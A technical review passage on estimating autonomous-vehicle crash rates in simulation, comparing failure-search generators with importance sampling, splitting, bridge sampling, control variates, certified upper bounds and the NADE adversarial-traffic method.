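Delecki and colleagues compared DiFS with AST on problems that included landing a simulated spacecraft. The lander missed its pad in 91% of AST's runs, but these failures came close to only 3% of a reference set of true failures. With DiFS, the lander missed in 67% of runs, and the failures covered 88% of the set. A true failure counts as covered if at least one generated failure is near it, so a generator can score well while producing some kinds of failure far more often than they really occur.

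The reference set came from naive Monte Carlo, which took 2 billion runs for the lander, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core. Those runs also gave the failure probability, about 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ per run, so the computation needed to check DiFS's sampling was already enough to estimate how often failures happen.

In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to varying starting positions at a simulated four-way intersection. The vehicle under test enters from the south and measures the position and speed of one other car with a noisy sensor. The team trained a separate diffusion model for each road the other car could arrive from. For comparison, they ran about 771 million naive Monte Carlo simulations, which took three weeks on a computer cluster.

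| Other car arrives from | Crashes per million ordinary runs | Crashes among the diffusion model's runs | True crashes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.5 | 21.3% | 80% |
| West | 22 | 0.9% | 43% |
| East | 92 | 1.6% | 78% |
| North | 757 | 0.5% | 90% |

In ordinary runs, a car from the north causes a crash about 520 times as often as a car from the south, but in the diffusion models' runs, crashes with a car from the south are about 44 times as common as those with a car from the north. A tester who relied on the generated crash percentages would rank the least dangerous direction as the most dangerous.

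The diffusion models found a wider range of crashes than the cross-entropy method, which covered 24% to 48% of the true crashes in three scenarios and found none when the car came from the south. But only the Monte Carlo runs gave crash probabilities. Wang and colleagues set the noise level to obtain a reasonable failure rate, so even those probabilities do not apply to a real sensor.

### A commercial truck

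Most of this work has tested simple driving models. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, July 2026) reports the first use of AST and DiFS on a commercial system, in a project with the trucking company Torc Robotics. In the simulated highway scene, a car cuts in ahead of an autonomous truck while the test program adds errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position. The errors are normally distributed and grow with distance, with a standard deviation along the road of 2 metres for a car 50 metres ahead.

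| Method | Training runs | Evaluation runs | Runs with a crash | Computing cost per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Monte Carlo | None | 2,000 | 0 | Not applicable |
| AST | 1,000 | 300 | About 95% | $0.02 |
| DiFS | 1,000 | 300 | 3% (9 crashes) | $0.52 |

Both searches found crashes that naive Monte Carlo missed, but their crash percentages depend heavily on how the team configured the search. One setting is the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update. In preliminary 300-run trials with the same truck and noise model, AST caused crashes in 96% of runs at one learning rate and in only 3% at either a higher or a lower rate.

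Despite the paper's title, Warner and colleagues didn't calculate likelihood-ratio weights or estimate a crash probability. The only evidence about the crash rate comes from the 2,000 runs without a crash. By the rule of three (3 divided by the number of runs), the rate is below 0.15% per cut-in at 95% confidence for this scene and this noise, so the true rate could be one in a thousand or one in a billion.

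The AST crashes were also far from the most likely ones. Their average log-probability was about 1,380 lower than that of the DiFS crashes, so for crashes of equal length, a typical AST crash would be about 10⁶⁰⁰ times less probable than a typical DiFS one. This is partly because AST kept pushing the position errors to the right early in the episode, which didn't contribute to the crash.

Such numbers also depend on the noise model, which treats errors at successive moments as independent. This makes a long series of errors in the same direction almost impossible, but a misaligned sensor could produce exactly that. Warner and colleagues did not measure the truck's sensor errors. They treat the error distribution in their model as the worst that a safety requirement would allow, and argue that any sensor that meets the requirement should be at least as safe. That may not hold for a sensor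 with smaller but persistent errors.

### Scoring realism

Researchers check generated crashes for realism in several ways. They look at whether the vehicles accelerate and turn within physical limits, stay on the road and move much as recorded vehicles do. Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with a simpler search that controlled one car's acceleration and steering directly, without a learned traffic model:

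| Measure for the vehicle that causes the crash | STRIVE | Simpler search |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 0.98 m/s² | 2.00 m/s² |
| Leaves the drivable area | 10.8% | 16.5% |
| Distance from the nearest recorded path | 0.72 m | 0.97 m |
| Improbability under the traffic model (negative log-likelihood) | 323 | 963 |
| Crash is avoidable | 83.5% | 73.4% |

STRIVE's crashes are more realistic on all five measures. But these measures only describe a crash once it is under way, so they don't show how many ordinary episodes occur between such crashes.

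Avoidability is hard to define. Rempe and colleagues call a crash avoidable if a second search can find a path that lets the vehicle under test escape it. That search uses the other vehicles' future movements, which a competent driver would have to guess. For the truck, Warner and colleagues classed a crash as unavoidable if escaping it required braking harder than 7 m/s², which is about the truck's limit. By this test, four of the nine DiFS crashes were unavoidable and five were planner failures. However, the braking required in the crashes exceeded this limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average, so earlier braking might have prevented some of the four.

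A developer has good reason to discard unavoidable crashes, since they reveal little about how to improve the planner, but a crash rate has to include them. Of the crash types STRIVE produced, collisions from behind had the highest share of unavoidable cases, and autonomous vehicles are also hit from behind on real roads.

*Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CRAG, a generator that learns what the moment of a crash looks like and then adjusts a traffic model until a background agent approaches that state. Despite the title, the experiments used synthetic crashes. For highways, the team combined the paths of real vehicles recorded at different times so that they overlapped, and for intersections, they ran a traffic model until vehicles collided. They chose to collect 7,000 examples each of front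 impacts, left sideswipes and right sideswipes, so the equal mix doesn't show how often each type happens on real roads.

CRAG's overall collision rate on the highway was 20% when the team requested left sideswipes, 15% for right sideswipes and 7.9% for front impacts. A cruder method that picks the riskiest predicted path had rates of 1.7% to 4.5%. CRAG's crash positions were also generally closer to those in the training set, but those crashes were synthetic, so the match doesn't show that CRAG's crashes resemble ones on the road. Control over the type of crash was uneven. When the team requested front impacts, CRAG produced them in only 0.6% of runs, compared with 1.6% for the cruder method.

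*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) presents CrashSim, which uses reconstructions of real crashes. Given a nuScenes scene and national crash statistics, an AI model suggests which car might cause a crash and how. CrashSim then retrieves a similar real crash and steers a diffusion model toward that crash's pattern of movement. CrashSim was more realistic than STRIVE in two respects that earlier methods had mostly ignored.

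The generated crashes differ from the real ones in what drivers do just before impact. Emergency responses such as hard braking took up 32% of the sequence in the real crashes, 22% in CrashSim's crashes, and 12% in CrashSim's crashes without its retrieval step. In STRIVE's crashes, the car at fault mostly kept accelerating.

Peng and colleagues also compared CrashSim's mix of crash types with the real mix, using the total variation distance, which is the share of crashes that would have to change category for the two mixes to match. Over five broad categories, the distance was 0.093, or about 9% of crashes. Without the AI model that examines the scene, it was 0.281. Lane-change crashes were still too common in CrashSim's mix, because nuScenes contains many interactions between cars in adjacent lanes.

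### From realistic to representative

Inferring a crash rate from a set of realistic crashes requires assuming that each crash could happen on the road, that the set includes every important kind of crash, that the kinds appear in their real-world proportions, and that those proportions determine the rate.

The evidence best supports the plausibility of individual crashes. CrashSim's drivers brake somewhat like real ones, and STRIVE's vehicles mostly stay on the road. But a set of plausible crashes may still leave out important kinds of crash. In the lunar-lander test, the search succeeded nine times out of ten but found only a narrow set of failures. STRIVE's experiments included only cars and trucks, so they could not reveal a crash with a pedestrian or a cyclist.

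CrashSim's 9% discrepancy is good evidence that a generator can come close to the real proportions of crash types, at least in broad categories. But it matches the proportions for human drivers, and an autonomous vehicle's mix of crashes depends on its own weaknesses. Waymo's cars, for example, have reduced intersection collisions more than other types, so the mix of their remaining crashes must differ from human drivers' mix.

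The last assumption fails even if the others hold. For any type of crash k,

rate of type k = P(k | crash) × μ.

CrashSim aims to match the first factor, the mix of crash categories, which does not determine the crash rate μ. A vehicle that crashes one-tenth as often in every category has the same mix. To find μ, a tester needs to know how many ordinary episodes the crashes represent, either from a count of those episodes or from likelihood-ratio weights.

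A search for crashes can produce numbers that look like risk statistics but don't show how often crashes happen. *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* (Moss, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), a Stanford project with advisers from the insurer Allstate, proposes combining the failure rate from adaptive stress testing with the average and worst closing speeds at impact. These figures can help compare two driving systems under the same search. But without weights, the average covers only the crashes that the search found, and a different search could change it.

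### What search is useful for

Developers don't need a crash rate to fix a fault. Lee and colleagues used AST on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and reported the near-collisions they found to its development team. A variant of AST looks for failures that occur in a new version of a system but not in an old one, which is useful before a software release. In the trucking project, the team reduced hundreds of AST crashes to three typical patterns of sensor error, which reproduced crashes in every scene the team tried. Peng and colleagues compared five planners and found that the gap between the best and worst scores, on a normalised scale, rose from 0.08 in ordinary scenes to 0.58 in CrashSim's.

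STRIVE exposed a basic flaw in its rule-based planner, which couldn't change lanes to avoid a crash. But frequencies matter when a developer uses the generated crashes to tune the planner. Adding them to the tuning data reduced collisions in difficult scenes from 68.6% to 51.4%, but increased them in regular scenes from 4.6% to 6.0%. By these figures, the change reduces collisions overall only if difficult scenes make up more than about 7.5% of driving, and the search can't measure that share. Rempe and colleagues avoided most of the trade-off by giving the planner a second set of parameters for dangerous situations, which kept the collision rate at 4.6% in regular scenes and reduced it to 54.3% in difficult ones.

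The crashes that a search finds can also help with estimation, because they show which kinds of episode a proposal distribution should make more frequent. A tester who built the proposal from those crashes alone would leave out any kind of crash that the search had missed. Adaptive estimators therefore combine searching for failures with calculating their probability.

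## How is the crash rate estimated when nobody knows where the failures lie?

With an adaptive estimator, the tester uses early results to choose later episodes, and keeps track of the probabilities so that the results still give a crash rate. To learn anything before the first crash, the tester needs a score f(x) for each episode x, such as the shortest time to collision, with low values for dangerous episodes. The tester then estimates the probability that f(x) is at or below a threshold γ, which marks a crash or something close to one.

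### A highway with 500 variables

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) extended importance sampling from simple cut-ins to a highway scene with about 500 variables. They trained several neural networks to imitate drivers in videos of Interstate 80 in California. The networks differed slightly, so the team fitted a normal distribution to the 404 numbers in each network's last layer. One draw from this distribution sets how the background cars drive in an episode. Each episode has six cars on about 2 km of road, with random starting positions, headings and speeds.

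The team searched for a proposal distribution with the cross-entropy method, using 100 rounds of 5,000 episodes, and then drew 100,000 new episodes from the best one. The proposal made background cars box in the vehicle under test, and raised the speed of the cars behind it by 20%. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as naive Monte Carlo. These are the estimates for a vehicle that drives by lidar, in events per million episodes, with standard errors:

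| Time-to-collision threshold | Naive, 1.3 million episodes | Naive, 100,000 | Cross-entropy, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 20 ± 14 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
| 0.15 s | 81 ± 8 | 100 ± 32 | 66 ± 15 |
| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

At 0.15 seconds, the standard error is about half that of naive Monte Carlo, so the method needs about a quarter as many episodes for the same precision. At 0.20 seconds, it does not reduce the number needed. The search used another 500,000 episodes, five times as many as the final estimate.

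The gain is so modest largely because there are so many variables. Suppose 400 independent standard normal variables have no effect on whether the vehicle crashes, and the proposal shifts each of them by δ. The shifts multiply the mean squared weight of the crashes by exp(400δ²), which is about 55 for δ = 0.1 and about 10⁴³ for δ = 0.5. O'Kelly and colleagues therefore kept the proposal close to ordinary traffic. It could move the average of each network parameter by at most 0.01 and could not change the spread. It also treated positions, speeds and driving style as independent, so it could not target values that are dangerous only in combination. The team left methods better suited to many variables for future work.

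The team measured time to collision from the centre of the vehicle and ended each episode on impact, so sideswipes score lower than front or rear collisions. A strict threshold therefore counts many sideswipes and can leave out slower crashes from ahead or behind. For a second vehicle, which drives by camera, the cross-entropy estimates were 33% to 56% below the naive ones at all four thresholds. This may be chance, because the naive estimates rested on few events, about six at the strictest threshold. But a proposal distribution that undersampled one kind of danger would produce the same pattern.

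### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting needs no likelihood-ratio weights. It breaks a rare event into a chain of commoner ones and multiplies their probabilities. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) combines it with adaptive importance sampling. A basic version works like this:

1. Simulate N ordinary episodes and set the first level at the score that the most dangerous tenth of them reach.
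2. Discard the rest and refill the set with altered copies of the survivors.
3. Set the next level at the most dangerous tenth of the new set, and repeat until the level reaches γ.

If there are five stages and one episode in ten passes each, the crash rate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001 per episode.

If the episodes in each stage were independent, each stage would add 0.9/(0.1N) = 9/N to the squared relative error, for a total of 45/N over five stages. For 90% confidence and a relative half-width of 0.3, N would need to be 30.07 × 45, or about 1,350. All five stages would then take about 6,800 episodes, compared with 3 million for naive Monte Carlo.

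Refilling the set requires more simulation. This is usually done with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which makes a small random change to a surviving episode and simulates the result. It rejects the change if the episode no longer passes the current level. Otherwise, it accepts the change with a probability chosen to preserve the proportions of ordinary traffic. If each copy takes ten such steps, the total rises to about 55,000 episodes. If copies remain similar to their parents, the estimate is also less precise than the formula predicts.

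*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) applies splitting to breaches of traffic rules, and refills the set by re-simulating part of a run from a chosen moment. The paper notes that splitting, unlike adaptive importance sampling, is guaranteed to converge as N grows without limit. This does not guarantee an accurate estimate from a test of limited length. In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) write that splitting has good theoretical properties, including unbiasedness, but that its variance depends on how freely the Markov chain moves. They know of no proof that the whole procedure is efficient. In their example with two variables and two main failure regions, splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low.

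### Neural bridge sampling

A hard level treats an episode that just misses it the same as one that was never dangerous. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replace the levels with a gradual penalty. At stage k, they sample episodes in proportion to

ρₖ(x) = p(x) · exp(−λₖ · max(f(x) − γ, 0)).

The method keeps the ordinary density p(x) for failures and lowers the density of safer episodes, more so the further they are from failure. The parameter λ sets the strength of this reduction. At λ = 0 the distribution matches ordinary traffic, and as λ grows only failures remain. The method raises λ in steps, choosing each step from the latest results.

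Because the penalty is gradual, the sampler can follow the slope of f toward danger while the slope of p keeps it near plausible episodes. Zₖ is the total of ρₖ over all episodes, and the ratio Zₖ/Zₖ₋₁ corresponds to the "one in ten" in splitting. Multiplying these ratios, with a final correction for samples that are not yet failures, gives the failure probability.

Bridge sampling estimates each ratio by comparing samples from two neighbouring stages with a distribution that lies between them. The estimate is accurate only if the two stages overlap well. Sinha and colleagues therefore train neural networks called normalising flows to map each stage to roughly the same standard normal distribution, which increases the overlap without changing the ratio.

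In theory, the computation needed for a given precision grows with (ln p)², where p is the failure probability, while for naive Monte Carlo it grows with 1/p. Reducing p from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ would then roughly double the computation instead of multiplying it by 100. This assumes a large sample and a Markov chain that moves freely through the failures.

None of the experiments involved road traffic. The table gives the mean squared relative error over ten trials. Every method had the same limit on simulations, which ranged from 50,000 to 100,000 depending on the problem. Always estimating zero would give an error of 1.

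| Problem | Failure probability | Naive Monte Carlo | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car climbing a hill | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Rocket landing, first design | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Rocket landing, second design | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Racing game, first driver | About 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.23 |
| Racing game, second driver | About 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.12 |

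Neural bridge sampling had the lowest error on every problem. Splitting did worse than naive Monte Carlo on the hill, where the failures form a thin, irregular region that is hard for a Markov chain to explore. In the racing game, the problem closest to driving, the typical random error of neural bridge sampling was still 35% to 48% of the true probability. The estimates were accurate enough to tell the two drivers apart. Their average scores were almost identical, 903 and 899, but the first failed about 2.6 times as often.

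### When the vehicle is unlike its surrogate

The tester can also build the proposal before the test, using a surrogate model of the vehicle. The tester needs the surrogate to calculate each manoeuvre's criticality, which is how often the manoeuvre occurs in ordinary traffic multiplied by the chance that it leads to a crash. If the surrogate brakes earlier than the real vehicle, some manoeuvres that the real vehicle can't handle will have a criticality of zero, and the test will rarely include them.

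*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) shows how the choice of surrogate affects the estimate in a simulated overtaking scenario. The vehicle under test passes two slower cars, and the nearer one may pull out in front of it. When the proposal came from a surrogate that was too cautious, the estimate did not converge to the crash rate from naive Monte Carlo. With an equal mixture of proposals from three surrogates (normal, aggressive and cautious), it converged for all three vehicles tested.

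An equal mixture spends many tests on situations that are dangerous only for the wrong surrogate. Yang and colleagues therefore add a learning phase of 35,000 to 49,000 tests. Reinforcement learning estimates the vehicle's chance of crashing after each manoeuvre, concentrating on manoeuvres where the surrogates' predictions are furthest off. The team then chooses the mixture that best fits these estimates. For a vehicle identical to the first surrogate, the method gave that surrogate 95% of the mixture. The table shows the number of tests needed for a relative half-width of 0.3:

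| Vehicle | Naive Monte Carlo | Equal mixture | Adapted mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 123 million | 4.46 million | 2.78 million |
| Second | 70 million | 1.94 million | 1.52 million |
| Third | 157 million | 5.74 million | 3.67 million |

The equal mixture cut the number of tests by a factor of about 27 to 36, and adapting the mixture saved 22% to 38% of the remaining tests. More importantly, using several surrogates enables the estimate to converge.

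Control variates correct for a poor surrogate after the test, without changing which episodes the tester runs. A control variate is a quantity that is correlated with the test result and has a known average. If its average in the sample differs from the known one, the tester can adjust the estimate to compensate. Yang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates*, build control variates from the proposals. Let qⱼ be the proposal from surrogate j and q the mixture that the test draws from. The ratio Zⱼ = qⱼ(x)/q(x) has a known average of 1 over episodes from q. The weighted test result is, as before, Y = I(x)p(x)/q(x). The intercept of a linear regression of Y on the differences Zⱼ − 1 is the estimate of the crash rate μ.

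If one surrogate gave the perfect proposal, I(x)p(x)/μ, then Y would equal μZⱼ in every episode, and the regression would remove all the random error. With an imperfect surrogate, the regression removes part of it.

A long episode has too many ratios to use, since three surrogates and 100 time steps give about 10⁴⁸ possible combinations. The "sparse" version therefore uses only the few moments when the test made a background car behave more dangerously than usual. In another overtaking test, naive Monte Carlo took 55,000 episodes to reach a relative half-width of 0.1, importance sampling took 385, and the control variates reduced this to 12. Over 100 repetitions, the control variates cut the number of tests by an average factor of 28.

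The conditions were favourable because crashes were not rare, as the figure of 55,000 implies a rate of about one in 200, and because one of the surrogates was the same type of driving model as the vehicle. A confidence interval from 12 results is also unreliable when the regression fits its coefficients to those same results.

### Five, ten or twenty tests

A regulator testing many vehicles on a track may be limited to a handful of runs for each. In *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) accept a biased estimate to control the error in such a small test. They choose a fixed set of scenarios, each representing the scenarios nearest to it. If wᵢ is the ordinary probability of the neighbourhood around scenario i, the estimated crash rate is the sum of wᵢ over the chosen scenarios in which the vehicle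 crashes.

The team selects the set by optimisation, mainly to minimise the largest error across surrogates with known crash rates. That largest error is also an upper bound on the error for the real vehicle if the vehicle behaves like some mixture of the surrogates. If it doesn't, the bound needs extra terms that nobody can calculate before the test.

Li and colleagues tried the method on cut-ins described by two numbers, the gap and the relative speed. Their four surrogates had crash rates between 0.00046 and 0.0049, and the vehicle under test had a rate of 0.0003, just outside this range. The average error was 0.0011 with five scenarios and 0.00085 with twenty, compared with 0.0037 and 0.0017 for scenarios spread evenly at random. The error with twenty scenarios is still almost three times the true crash rate, while reporting a rate of zero without running any tests would have given an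 error of only 0.0003. At this precision, the method might identify a vehicle that crashes in one cut-in out of a hundred, but it can't measure the crash rate of a good one.

### Upper bounds with guarantees

In safety decisions, underestimating the crash rate is worse than overestimating it, so Arief and colleagues' method, Deep-PrAE, aims for an upper bound. Their guarantee depends on a property they call orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if an episode ends in a crash, so does any episode at least as extreme in every variable. For example, if a cut-in with a certain gap and closing speed causes a crash, a cut-in with a smaller gap and a higher closing speed must also cause one.

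Under this assumption, if a tested episode is safe, every milder one is too. The team treats every other episode as a possible crash, so the resulting region can be too large but can't omit a real failure. They smooth the region's jagged boundary with a neural network, which they adjust so that it never labels an episode safe unless the tests have ruled out a crash. They then find the most likely point in each part of the region and sample from a mixture centred on these points.

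In the example with two variables, the probability was as low as 4 × 10⁻²⁴. A cross-entropy search with a single-peaked proposal found only one of the two main failure points and gave an estimate about 50% too low, yet its estimated relative error was usually below 5%. Deep-PrAE started from the same flawed samples and still produced a valid upper bound on the probability.

The team also tested a simulated car following another car whose driver changes acceleration every four seconds for a minute. They report that 1,000 simulations, taking about 400 seconds, could show whether the crash rate was below 10⁻⁸, while naive Monte Carlo would take 3.7 months. But they describe this task only as close to monotone, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply. Other driving situations clearly break the monotonicity assumption. For example, a pedestrian who runs across the road faster may be out of the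 way before the car arrives.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, published an upper bound in April 2026 that needs no assumption about where the failures are. It requires a defensive mixture with a share α of ordinary traffic, which caps the weights at W = 1/α. With probability at least 1 − δ,

μ ≤ μ̂ + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7W ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

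where μ̂ is the importance-sampling estimate and V is the sample variance of the weighted results. The bound holds for any number of tests n, whereas the usual confidence interval relies on n being large enough for a normal approximation.

The last term allows for failures that the test hasn't seen. In the earlier 570-episode test that missed the debris crashes, the confidence interval ended below the true rate of 0.00002. For that test, this formula gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.03, which is correct but too loose to be useful. The tester would need to run about 1.7 million episodes for the last term alone to fall to 0.00001.

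Failures are much more common in Dietrich and colleagues' own examples. In a simulated quadrotor flight, the failure probability was about 0.0137. A million weighted samples gave an upper bound of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from the standard method for unweighted samples. Their model of the failure region missed some failures, but the bound remained valid because 85% of the samples came from the ordinary distribution.

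### Missed failure modes

All of these methods can miss a kind of crash. They differ in what they assume about the failures and in what happens when that assumption is wrong:

| Method | Assumption about the failures | Effect of a missed kind of crash |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy search | The proposal can cover every failure region | The estimate is usually too low |
| Multilevel splitting | The score gives warning of every kind of crash | That kind can disappear at an early level; larger batches reduce the risk |
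| Neural bridge sampling | As for splitting, with a score that has a usable slope | Gradual penalties help the sampler move between regions, without a guarantee |
| Adaptive mixture of surrogates | Some surrogate recognises every dangerous state | The estimate is usually too low; more varied surrogates reduce the risk |
| Sparse control variates | As for the proposals they adjust | They cannot restore a crash that the test never produced |
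| Few-shot testing | The vehicle behaves like a mixture of the surrogates | The error bound no longer holds |
| Deep-PrAE | A more extreme episode is never safer | It still counts toward the upper bound, if the assumption is true |
| Finite-sample bound | None | It still counts toward the upper bound, which is loose in a short test |

Better mathematics can improve the last row only so far. Suppose a kind of crash has probability ε in ordinary traffic, the proposal doesn't make it more common, and a share α of the tests is drawn from ordinary traffic. By the rule of three, the tester needs about 3/(αε) tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it. With half the tests drawn from ordinary traffic, ruling out an unknown kind of crash with a probability of 0.00001 takes about 600,000 tests, twice as many as with naive Monte Carlo. To run fewer tests, the tester has to rely on knowledge about the vehicle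 or the traffic, such as a varied set of surrogates or good evidence that harder braking ahead is always more dangerous.

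## How can background vehicles attack the car without biasing the result?

Background vehicles can attack the car without biasing the result if the tester weights each crash by its likelihood ratio. These weights are hard to keep manageable over an episode with hundreds of decisions. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) does so by altering very few decisions. In its naturalistic and adversarial driving environment (NADE), nearly all vehicles drive as they do in the NDE nearly all the time. At selected moments, one of them becomes much more likely to do something dangerous.

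### Weights over a long episode

Their simulated traffic advances in steps of one second. At step k, each background vehicle i chooses a manoeuvre uᵢ(k), with probabilities that depend on the current state s(k), meaning the positions and speeds of the vehicles. Feng and colleagues assume that the vehicles choose simultaneously and independently, so the probability of an episode is a product over time steps and vehicles:

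P(x) = P(s(0)) · ∏ₖ ∏ᵢ P(uᵢ(k) | s(k)).

If the tester keeps the starting states but draws the manoeuvres from other distributions q, the likelihood-ratio weight is also a product:

w(x) = ∏ₖ ∏ᵢ [P(uᵢ(k) | s(k)) / q(uᵢ(k) | s(k))].

A decision that keeps its ordinary probabilities contributes a ratio of 1. The tester doesn't alter the decisions of the vehicle under test, so they contribute no ratio, and the method can treat that vehicle as a black box.

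Suppose the tester slightly alters every decision of 20 cars over 50 seconds, or 1,000 decisions. Each decision's ratio averages 1 over the test. Suppose its mean square is 1.01, so it typically differs from 1 by about 10%. If the decisions are independent and don't affect whether the vehicle crashes, altering them multiplies the mean squared weight of the crashes by 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. The test then needs about 21,000 times as many episodes as it would without those alterations. If the tester alters only five such decisions, the factor is 1.01⁵, or about 1.05.

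Feng and colleagues make the same point with a lower bound on the variance of one weighted result, μ²(e^D − 1), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the perfect proposal and the one in use. D adds up over the altered decisions, so the bound grows exponentially with their number. They prove that if the tester alters only a few critical decisions, this part of the variance depends only on those decisions. The variance also has a second term, which is small if the critical decisions largely determine whether a crash happens. The theorem assumes that the critical decisions are independent of all the others, which is at best roughly true in traffic. The reduction in variance depends on this assumption, but the estimate is unbiased even when the assumption fails.

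### Scenario libraries

The method finds the critical decisions using criticality, a measure some of the same researchers had developed for short scenarios. Feng and colleagues took the idea from ISO 26262, an international vehicle safety standard that rates a hazard by its severity, how often drivers meet it and how well they can control it. The criticality of a scenario is its frequency in ordinary traffic multiplied by the surrogate's chance of crashing in it. A meteor strike has a low criticality because it almost never happens, even though its danger would put it near the top in a search for the worst case.

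A scenario library is the set of scenarios whose criticality exceeds a threshold. Feng, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II*, built one for cut-ins from 414,770 recorded examples. They divided the possible gaps and relative speeds into 3,420 cells. They searched from 50 starting points, expanded from each critical cell to its neighbours, and put 184 cells in the library. The tester draws most tests from the library in proportion to criticality, and a small share ε from the other cells.

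They also tried 30 seconds of following another car and a highway exit, where failure means missing the exit. The relative half-width was 0.3 for the cut-ins and 0.2 for the others.

| Case | Tests in ordinary proportions | Tests from the library | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 96,300 | 51 | 1,888 |
| Highway exit | 660,000 | 2,600 | 255 |
| Car-following | 18.75 million | 50 | 375,000 |

Feng and colleagues attribute the wide differences between the ratios mainly to how closely each surrogate resembled the tested vehicle. In theory, a single test would suffice if the vehicle's chance of crashing were the same multiple of the surrogate's in every scenario and the library contained every scenario in which the vehicle can crash. The surrogate's overall crash rate can therefore be wrong as long as its relative crash probabilities across scenarios are right. But with ε = 0.05, only two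 or three of the 51 cut-in tests came from outside the library, far too few to show whether the library was missing any crash scenarios.

Car-following needed a different way of building the library. Three starting conditions and 30 successive accelerations make 33 variables, and there are more than 10⁴⁴ possible sequences of acceleration. The team worked instead with 45,885 states, each a combination of speed, gap and closing speed. If the leading car's manoeuvre u takes the two cars from state s to state s′, its criticality is

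V(u | s) = P(u | s) · C(s′),

where C(s′) is the total criticality of all the manoeuvres available in s′, and equals 1 if s′ is a crash. Reinforcement learning applied this rule repeatedly until danger near the crash had spread back to the states that lead to it, which took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. In one dangerous state, the library's most probable braking was 3.4 m/s², not the maximum of 4 m/s², because maximum braking is rarer in ordinary driving.

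### One second in the NADE

No one could list every scenario for a whole highway. The NADE therefore calculates criticality afresh at each step, for the traffic that has actually developed around the vehicle under test. A step has six parts:

1. List the nearby background vehicles and the ordinary probability of each of their 33 possible manoeuvres (a lane change to either side or one of 31 accelerations).
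2. Use the surrogate to estimate the chance that each manoeuvre leads to a crash with the vehicle under test.
3. Multiply the two numbers to get the manoeuvre's criticality V, and add up each vehicle's values to get its total, C.
4. Select the vehicle with the highest total, provided that it exceeds a threshold such as zero. If none does, all vehicles follow their ordinary distributions.
5. Draw the selected vehicle's manoeuvre from a mixture, and those of all other vehicles from their ordinary distributions.
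6. Multiply the episode's weight by P/q for the selected vehicle's manoeuvre, and advance the traffic by one second.

The mixture in part 5 is

q(u | s) = ε·P(u | s) + (1 − ε)·V(u | s)/C(s).

Dividing V by C makes the criticalities add up to one, so q is a proper probability distribution. Because ε is positive, q never excludes a manoeuvre that can occur in ordinary traffic, so the estimate is unbiased. Liu and colleagues describe the same weighted average in their 2026 account of the method, but they print the formula as ε·V/C with ε = 3,000. Those values add up to 3,000, so they can't be probabilities.

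Suppose a car is slightly ahead of the vehicle under test in the next lane. These invented numbers reduce its choices to three, with ε = 0.5:

| Manoeuvre | Ordinary probability | Surrogate's chance of a crash | Criticality | Probability in the test | Ratio P/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.9989 | 0 | 0 | 0.49945 | 2 |
| Slow down alongside | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000005 | 0.1005 | 0.00995 |
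| Cut in | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.00002 | 0.40005 | 0.00025 |

The car's total criticality is 0.000025. A second car, 60 metres ahead in the same lane as the vehicle under test, has a total of 0.000001, so the algorithm selects only the first car. The test probability of the cut-in is half its ordinary probability plus half its share of the criticality: 0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40005.

If the surrogate is accurate and no other manoeuvre is altered, about 8% of these tests end in a crash. After weighting, cut-ins contribute 0.40005 × 0.2 × 0.00025 = 0.00002 and slowing down contributes 0.000005. These add up to the ordinary crash rate of 0.000025 per episode.

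If the surrogate is wrong and the real vehicle crashes in 40% of cut-ins, the weighted contribution becomes 0.40005 × 0.4 × 0.00025 = 0.00004, which is again the correct value, 0.0001 × 0.4. The surrogate's 20% crash rate affects only how often the test includes a cut-in, and the weight corrects for that.

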